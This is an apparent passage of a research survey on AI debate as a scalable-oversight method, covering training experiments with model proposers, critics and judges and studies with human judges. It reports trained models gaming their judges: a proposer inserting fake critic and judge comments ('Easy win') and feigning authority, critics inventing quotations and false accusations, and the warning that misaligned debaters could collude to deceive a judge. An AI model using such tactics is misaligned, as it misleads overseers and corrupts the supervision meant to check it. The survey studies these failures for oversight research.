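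Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The debaters' tactics also worked on a different judge. Across stages of training, their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o as judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates before the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned some tricks specific to the original judge.

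In both experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. They could measure whether the debates helped a judge, but not whether training made a model more likely to give correct answers.

### A proposer trained with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

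In the baseline, the proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace human ones. In debate, a critic replies to the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

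One model plays both roles and learns from both. Each player can reason privately before writing what the other player and the judge will see. The experimenters kept the true answers out of this training and used them only for measurement. To estimate an upper limit on performance, they trained another proposer directly on the true answers.

Only the proposer's first solution matters after training, so Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues a case regardless of the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as pressure from the critic makes the proposer's solutions more accurate.

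### When reward and accuracy part

The experimenters tracked the proposer's reward, its accuracy, and how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. For the last of these they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP is the number of correct answers that the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct scores 0.

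Suppose a proposer gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Early in training, the judge approves 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.70 and the MCC is

(60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100 ≈ 0.52.

Later the proposer is no more accurate, but it has learned to sound more certain, and the judge approves 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.96 and the MCC has dropped to 0.20. Judge accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 72%, because most of the answers are correct and the judge is right to approve them. The MCC is therefore a clearer sign of judge hacking than accuracy is.

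The baseline followed this pattern, with its reward rising during training while the MCC fell and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose more slowly and the MCC stayed steady for much longer. Accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

The transcripts show that the baseline proposer was winning by declaring problems flawed, taking shortcuts, and writing in an authoritative tone. It also inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments after 30% of the training, and almost all did after 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

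In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives right after letter 8 is done and is typed next, which leaves one order for each possible set of earlier letters on the pile, or 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. But if k earlier letters remain, the secretary can type letter 9 at any of k + 1 points, or may have typed it before lunch. Adding up these k + 2 possibilities for every set gives 704. No critic took part, but the proposer followed its solution with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name) and "Easy win", and the judge approved the answer.

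With a real critic, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Some of the critic's objections were very good. In one problem about three positive numbers, the proposer's answer relied on their being the roots of a particular cubic equation. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that this equation has only one real root, so the numbers could not exist, and the judge rejected the answer.

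### What the 45% means

The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The gap recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

The percentage is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same two-point gain would recover about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

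The comparison of peaks also leaves out debate's main benefit, which is that training past the peak does much less harm than it does with the baseline. Finding the baseline's peak requires the true answers, and without them a developer would see only a rising reward and would probably train past it. Kenton and colleagues consider this benefit more important than the two points.

The two set-ups differed in more than the critic. Debate was less stable to train, so the experimenters cut its learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly has less opportunity to find tricks, which may account for some of the delay in judge hacking. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because accuracy held up even after the players seemed to have stopped improving. Matches between earlier and later versions of the two players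 suggested that both had stopped by about 40% of the way through training.

Two other attempts to protect the judge failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to fool it faster than in the baseline. Requiring short numbered steps, to make solutions easier to read, lowered the proposer's peak accuracy, and its performance later declined faster.

### Keeping the critic short

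In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge was biased towards long arguments, and the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the proposer's answer was correct. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, as one would expect when correct answers earn no more reward than wrong ones.

The experimenters then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All three worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even with a limit, the critic wrote in bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their catastrophic flaws. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex, but these objections rarely won a majority of the votes.

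Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. However, a 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The critic also has an advantage because it replies to a finished solution, while the proposer must prepare for objections it hasn't seen. The researchers consider this partly desirable, since it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution.

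The critic's instructions made little difference in the long run. In most runs, it was prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but it received reward only for rejections, and by the end it rarely conceded. Prompting it to make the strongest case against the solution produced the same behaviour.

The reward also overrode instructions to the proposer. In a separate test, the experimenters told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Training raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, probably because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending an error. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training. They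 also warn that debate gives accurate supervision only if both players try to win. Models that were already misaligned could work together to deceive the judge.

Elasky and colleagues had found that untrained critics help when they are better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tested whether they could train their critic to do this. It learned to classify fixed solutions reasonably well when they used the true answers to reward it, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Recognizing a wrong solution was therefore not enough to persuade the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too noisy, for the critic to learn how.

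### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test whether a less capable judge would rely more on the debate, the experimenters stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely work out the answer on its own.

With the weakened judge, both MCC and accuracy were higher with one critique than with none, and higher still when the proposer rebutted the critique. With a rebuttal, proposer accuracy was nearly the same as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped, probably because a single critique was enough to keep that judge's verdicts reliable.

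This is some of the best evidence so far that longer debates can help a judge that lacks ability rather than information. In Elasky and colleagues' tests with untrained models, rebuttals added almost nothing. But the improvement came without the careful exchange that the theory describes. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. The rebuttal may have helped mainly by making the judge look at the mathematics again instead of believing whoever spoke last. In the transcripts, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when there was a rebuttal.

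The results with the weakened judge also suggest that the critic's honesty matters little to the proposer's peak accuracy. When the experimenters told both players to mislead, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts were worse, but the proposer's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level.

### A critic that got correct answers rejected

A smaller experiment from 2026 used Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the short format, the critic replied once to the solution. The long format added an answer from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

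The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, it ended higher under both forms of debate than under training without a critic, but lower than under training on the true answers. In the long format, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the long format it also learned to begin by agreeing with the proposer and then attack the solution in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

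A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge has become so biased against the proposer that correct solutions receive an average reward of only 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05. If half the attempts are correct, the average is 0.125. Training subtracts that average, so correct solutions score 0.075 above it and wrong ones 0.075 below. The proposer still learns to solve the problem, although the judge rejects most of its correct work. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies scalable oversight, also says that judge accuracy need not increase, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

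This only works while the two rewards differ. If the critic became persuasive enough to bring both to zero, there would be nothing to learn from, much as in the Gemini runs without a word limit. A judge that rejects correct answers is also useless to anyone who wants to read the debate before accepting a solution.

The evidence for an improvement over the baseline is weak, because it comes from one run per format and the experimenters spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for training without a critic. When they used a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the formats were no longer clearly different. That judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little. The Qwen judge also came to reject more correct solutions in the long format, though more gradually.

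### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive and noisy, so Arcadia Alignment simulated training by selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" became the proposer's score.

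Best-of-N selection then makes either side stronger. If a solution's score ranks r from the bottom among 50, the probability that it wins a best-of-n draw is

(r/50)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/50)<sup>n</sup>.

For the top solution, this is 2% when n = 1 and about 18% when n = 10. The critic likewise favours critiques that lower the proposer's score. Because all the scores already exist, the experimenters can strengthen one side without changing the other, which is difficult in ordinary training. The method costs about $500 per question, so the main results come from only 28 questions.

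The questions covered programming, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. When the judge saw only the proposer's solutions, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose, as in the Gemini baseline.

Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and on programming and proofs it reduced judge hacking. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but did harm on proofs. Letting the proposer write as much extra reasoning as a whole debate contained helped less than debate on programming and puzzles, but more on proofs.

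However, strengthening the critic or the rebuttals produced no detectable gain in proposer accuracy on any of the three tasks. Most of the benefit came from adding ordinary critiques not selected for persuasiveness.

A follow-up analysis in the comments suggests a reason. The judge's score for a solution varies from one critique to another, and averaging over several critiques raised accuracy a great deal. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A single misleading critique can do more damage when only the most damaging one counts. For example, a correct solution might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 after five critiques, and a wrong one 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The correct solution has the higher average (0.70 against 0.48), but the wrong one has the higher minimum (0.3 against 0.2).

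One of the published examples shows that a winning critique need not be accurate. A program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. A weak critique used N = 2 and M = 1, calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right. This left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique used the same input, gave 4 as the right value and concluded that the formula was wrong, which reduced the proposer's chance to zero. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and the walk from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The input does refute the formula, but both critiques miscalculated the value. Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample.

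Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training the critic helps. Strong selection from a limited pool makes the estimates noisy, so the study could have missed a small benefit. A stronger critic might also become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one, and the proposer may not have reached that point in the experiment.

### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's simulation, an untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues report that training against a frozen critic was no better than training without a critic in preliminary runs, and they conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

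This could be because selection finds the best of 50 solutions to one question and carries nothing over to the next. A proposer in training meets the same critic thousands of times and can develop a habit that defeats it on every question. One such habit is impersonating the judge, which would probably never appear among 50 ordinary solutions. Kenton and colleagues found signs that these tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, a proposer rewarded for true answers earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was much smaller for the proposer rewarded by the judge. The judge's weaknesses seem to be similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot capture learning across questions.

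Both views could therefore be right at different stages, since an ordinary critic may be enough until the proposer adapts to it. A direct test would be to train one proposer against a frozen critic and another against a learning critic, with the same judge, tasks and learning rate. The preliminary Gemini runs come closest to this, but Kenton and colleagues give few details of them.

The two mathematics experiments also seem to disagree, since debate preserved the judge's reliability with Gemini and damaged it with Qwen. The critic had the last word in both the main Gemini format and the Qwen formats, so that advantage alone cannot explain the difference. The judge's ability probably matters more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could reason at length and solve most of the problems itself. After Kenton and colleagues took away its reasoning, it was easily swayed by a bluffing critic, as the Llama judge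 was. The word limit probably also helped by leaving the Gemini critic less room for rhetoric.

Kenton and colleagues point to another difference. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the easier problems in its experiment, and they think this is why the experimenters handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. A critic has fewer chances to win honestly when the proposer is usually right. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of the time, compared with 35% when 65% are correct. Almost any further gain must come from attacking correct work. As a proposer improves, its critic has more to gain by misleading the judge, so a format that works early in training may need stronger restraints later.

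None of these experiments measured honesty directly. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble recognising persuasive but unsound arguments in work without such answers, like open-ended research.

### Learned play and the pixel game

In the MNIST game, Irving and colleagues also kept the judge fixed, but their debaters searched on the image under debate instead of learning, which came close to the best possible play against that judge. The language models had to learn tactics on some problems and use them on others, and the Gemini results suggest that this favours general tricks over solving each problem in detail. Arcadia Alignment's selection method is closer to the pixel search because it works on one question at a time with full access to the judge's scores,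 but it chooses among only 50 solutions written by a model, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

The pixel game also required one side to be honest, so no program had to discover whether honesty was the better strategy. The Gemini proposer could give any answer, and its rising accuracy is direct evidence that debate rewards can teach a model to be right more often. The closest image experiment is the later repeat, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, where the proposer also chose its answer. With a fixed judge, stronger search made a lone consultant less accurate and left debate's accuracy about the same, which resembles the effect of longer training on the Gemini models.

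The pixel game gave both sides the same number of genuine pixels, so neither could win by revealing more pixels or inventing them. The Gemini critic, by contrast, needed a word limit. Critics facing the weakened Gemini judge could invent quotations from a solution, and the judge often believed them even though it had been given the solution.

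## Human judges compared with model judges

The Gemini critic learned to invent quotations because its judge believed them. The 2018 proposal relied on human judges, who might not believe such quotations or might be fooled by something else. Since 2025, three experiments have shown debates between language models to more than 900 people in total. In two, people became more accurate after a debate. In the third, changes in rhetoric shifted their verdicts even though the evidence stayed the same.

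### A judge that debaters cannot query at will

The MNIST classifier gives the same output for the same pixels, however many debates it has judged. A prompted language model is similar, though it has far more knowledge. Human judges have opinions as well as knowledge, and they get tired. They can also ask for missing evidence and may remember which tricks fooled them last time. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision.

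Human judges are slow, which gives them some protection against debaters who could find a machine's blind spots by trial and error. The MNIST search queried its judge 1.62 million times for one image and order of play. At 11 minutes each, the average length of a session in one of the human experiments, that many consultations would take a person almost 34 years without a break.

This protection disappears if the debaters practise on a model of human verdicts, as the 2018 paper proposed. They would then adapt to that model's errors, much as debaters did when Kenton and colleagues trained them against a weakened Gemini judge, whose verdicts became less reliable as training continued.

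### Opinions formed before the debate

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people are more likely to accept "All fish live in water, and trout live in water, so trout are fish" than "All whales live in water, and trout live in water, so trout are whales." Both arguments are invalid for the same reason, but the first has a true conclusion.

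In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might favor answers they already believe. If this bias is strong enough, a debater with a popular answer can win with bad arguments, and training will reward models for telling judges what they already think. The cat-versus-dog games could not test this because the judges had no prior opinion about which animal was in the hidden photograph.

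Irving and Askell suggested finding people who judge well, training them, and having several people work together. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds on their ideas. It asks whether supervision would improve if developers gave more weight to confident verdicts, pooled several people's verdicts, or let people discuss a question before deciding. It also asks whether giving people more time to reflect would be worth getting fewer verdicts.

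Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had opinions, COVID-19. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates to act as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. They gave an answer, followed three rounds of debate or consultancy by GPT-4o, and then answered again. The models could cite reference sources, and judges could question them in both formats.

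The table shows judge accuracy over 448 sessions of each format.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges' final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). Among sceptics, the difference was only 4.7 points. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 for this smaller difference and a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The value in the text fits the number of sessions much better. The sessions came from only 68 people, so they are not fully independent.

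The sceptics' general views hardly affected their accuracy on these claims. They began the debate sessions at 62.0% accuracy, about two points below the mainstream group, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate can correct people whose beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

A single adviser can easily change a judge's mind. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued against it, while those who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the right one. Most of the harm in consultancy therefore came from deference to the consultant rather than stubbornness. Adding an opponent reduced this harm. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

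Judges were overconfident in both formats. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the debate score and better than the consultancy score.

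### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues had earlier studied how debaters' beliefs affect their arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they studied the judges' beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people follow closely. For example, participants first said whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist, then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks such aircraft don't exist will tend to pick the second, which is false. About half the participants held the correct general belief.

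Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the specific statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and the participants answered again. The debaters knew more than the judge, but not because the experimenters had hidden a text from the judge. Since the debaters had no verified quotations, the judge had to decide which of their factual claims to believe. Each person took part in only one session, which rules out learning and fatigue from earlier debates.

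| Experiment | People | Accuracy before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The paper reports 507 human judgments, but the group sizes behind its percentages add up to 493. After correction for the number of tests, only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028). In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. As in the COVID-19 experiment, the lone consultant changed more minds but did not make people more accurate.

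However, the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, below chance, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions, it was only 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, and because the groups were so small, a 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −6 to 24 points. The judges also participated more in consultancy, since they questioned the consultant but only read the debates.

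In the two discussion experiments, participants also answered the same question before and after a debate, and only then began their discussion. Combining them with the main debate group gives a better estimate of what debate added. Accuracy among these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The combined group started close to chance, so the ten-point gain is harder to explain by an unusually low starting point. It is also smaller than the 16-point gain in the paper's abstract.

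People's accuracy still varied with their prior beliefs after the debate. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the correct general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the mistaken one, which narrowed the gap from about 42 points to 26. Belief bias may explain some of the remaining gap, but people with the correct belief may also know more about the subject and so be better at spotting false claims.

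In the experiment with a related question, someone who had read the debate about the 1970s ban might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, because these people were about as accurate as those who answered the debated question. But their accuracy was not significantly above chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, so the result is compatible with either full transfer or very little.

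People's confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, although their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, their confidence rose by about ten points, and verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts.

### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models. The table shows the models' accuracy when the experimenters gave them no beliefs to adopt.

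| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

This doesn't prove that debate helps people and not models. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so even the worst model started well above the human groups and had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 of a possible 15.2 points, or 37%, while people in the main debate group gained 16.3 of a possible 58.7, or 28%. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, as much as debate did.

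The three small models had the more basic problem of favouring whichever argument came first. After the debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Their losses in the table come mainly from debates in which the false side came first, so they reflect this habit more than the persuasiveness of the false arguments.

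To make the comparison fairer, the experimenters instructed each model to adopt either the correct general belief or the mistaken one, which brought average accuracy before the debate close to 50% for the larger models. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, gains close to the human average. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed on average, but their accuracy moved in opposite directions under the two beliefs. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the mistaken belief and rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the correct one.

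A model following such an instruction differs from a person who is wrong. The prompt told it to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may show which instruction had more influence on its answers. A person who has never heard of supersonic passenger flights learns something when a debater mentions Concorde. The model already has that information and must judge whether its character would be convinced. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, their human experiments resemble the hidden-text experiments more than the lack of a hidden text suggests.

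### Rhetoric before human judges

In the experiments on prior beliefs, both debaters received the same style instructions. In their detective debates, Liu and colleagues gave one side a rhetorical advantage through anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or greater length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side.

The design isolates the effect of rhetoric fairly well. The experimenters wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, then regenerated only one side's later speeches. They altered the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so the shift cannot come from the truth being easier to defend. Each person judged a single debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

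Keeping the opponent's speeches unchanged may have exaggerated the effect, because the opponent couldn't point out, for example, that the other side was hiding a weak argument behind jargon. Screening the debates on six model judges probably exaggerated it too, since the 8.6-point estimate is for rhetoric that had already worked on models.

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly identified the altered side. These participants chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it. But because they were asked after deciding, some may have looked for faults in the side they had already rejected.

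People were also more accurate when the honest side spoke first, at 63% compared with 41%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the honest side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could equally mean that the first pair of mysteries was easier. Judging by these figures, people named the culprit only about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Human judges of the QuALITY debates did far better, but they had verified quotations to rely on. Here, participants who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on matters such as motive. That fits the earlier finding, although participants chose for themselves what to rely on, and some cases may have offered more physical evidence than others.

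### The argument for juries

A bias that moves verdicts by a few points on average can cause many more wrong verdicts if debaters learn when to use it. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough. Suppose a person answers 10,000 ordinary questions and gets 100 (1%) wrong. If trained debaters can steer each debate towards one of those 100 questions, the person could be wrong in every debate.

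The post proposes a rule that lets the critic overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%. The proposer then wins only if its argument holds up whichever answers the critic replaces. This protects against the judge's errors even when nobody knows where they are, but only if the 1% limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, which may look nothing like ordinary ones. A commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on them, or raising the critic's limit until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly.

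Juries are a simpler precaution. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might prevent this. Suppose each of three judges has a 20% chance of falling for a certain false argument. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them fall for it is

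3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10%. If they all have the same blind spot, it stays at 20%, and adding more judges does not help. Debaters who train against a jury will also look for arguments that work on most of its members, which are the arguments for which errors are least independent.

Model judges make many of the same mistakes as each other. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest judges mostly made their mistakes on the same answers.

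Carro and colleagues simulated human juries by grouping 216 individual verdicts into 72 sets of three people who had read the same debate, then calculating what each group would have decided. Majority decisions were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident members' votes were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

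Those gains compare the same groups before and after a debate and do not show that three judges are better than one. Majority voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right, so it exaggerates any improvement that crosses 50%. If each member is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

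p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With the pooled individual accuracies of 48.5% before the debate and 58.6% after it, this gives majority-vote accuracies of about 47.7% and 62.8%. A ten-point individual gain becomes a 15-point group gain, which is almost exactly what the experimenters found for majority voting. The result is consistent with people making fairly independent errors. However, it implies that tripling the number of judges adds only about four points of accuracy after the debate, and 72 groups are too few to confirm an advantage of that size.

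Discussion did not make people more accurate. In rooms of two to four participants, accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after a discussion of three to ten minutes, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who talked with two models, each instructed to hold a different general belief, improved by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance.

The jurors in the model panels were too alike. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the experimenters gave two copies one belief and the third the other. When the panel had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the experimenters counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. But the jurors did tend to conform. Even when they didn't have to agree, 25% of jurors in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority.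 Increasing the panel from three jurors to seven produced no significant gain in any format.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in seven-member panels that mixed five different models, but lowered it slightly in panels of identical models. This supports the case for diversity, though the prompts for the mixed panels also included varied demographic descriptions, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. The debaters argued for fixed statements and did not adapt to the panel. The experiments therefore show how juries handle ordinary persuasion, but don't test whether they can resist debaters who search for their weaknesses, which is the strongest reason for having a jury.

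### What a model judge can stand in for

If a developer plans to use a model's verdicts as the reward, experiments with model judges test the intended setup. The model's own accuracy and weaknesses matter in this case, because it is not a proxy for a human judge.

Using a model to predict how people would judge is harder to justify. Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than model judges in every format. In the COVID-19 study, people were right 70.1% of the time after GPT-4o debates, and ordinary model judges were right 69.8% of the time. These similar averages don't show whether people and models were wrong about the same claims. When Rahman and colleagues prompted models to imitate particular kinds of people, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The prompted models may be better judges, but they are less faithful imitations, since a faithful one should be right about as often as the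 people it imitates.

Findings about confidence in human judges also do not transfer well to model judges. After a debate, human judges were more likely to be right when they were confident, but Claude judges that had been told to adopt a mistaken belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. A rule that relies on confident verdicts could therefore work with human judges but fail with model judges.

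Models are more useful for finding problems to test on people. They can read every debate in both orders or compare dozens of prompts, which would cost far too much with human participants. The rhetoric that Liu and colleagues screened on six models also influenced people, so the models' weaknesses gave some indication of human ones. How closely the two match is unknown, because the experimenters did not show people the altered debates that had failed to sway any model. Some of those might have swayed people, and a developer who screened only with models would have missed them.

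None of the three human experiments trained its debaters to win. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. only prompted theirs, and Liu et al. told theirs which kind of rhetoric to use. The experiments so far don't show which human weaknesses a model would learn to exploit through training. Researchers could test this by showing people debates from early and late in a training run like the Gemini one and checking whether human verdicts get worse along with the model judge's.
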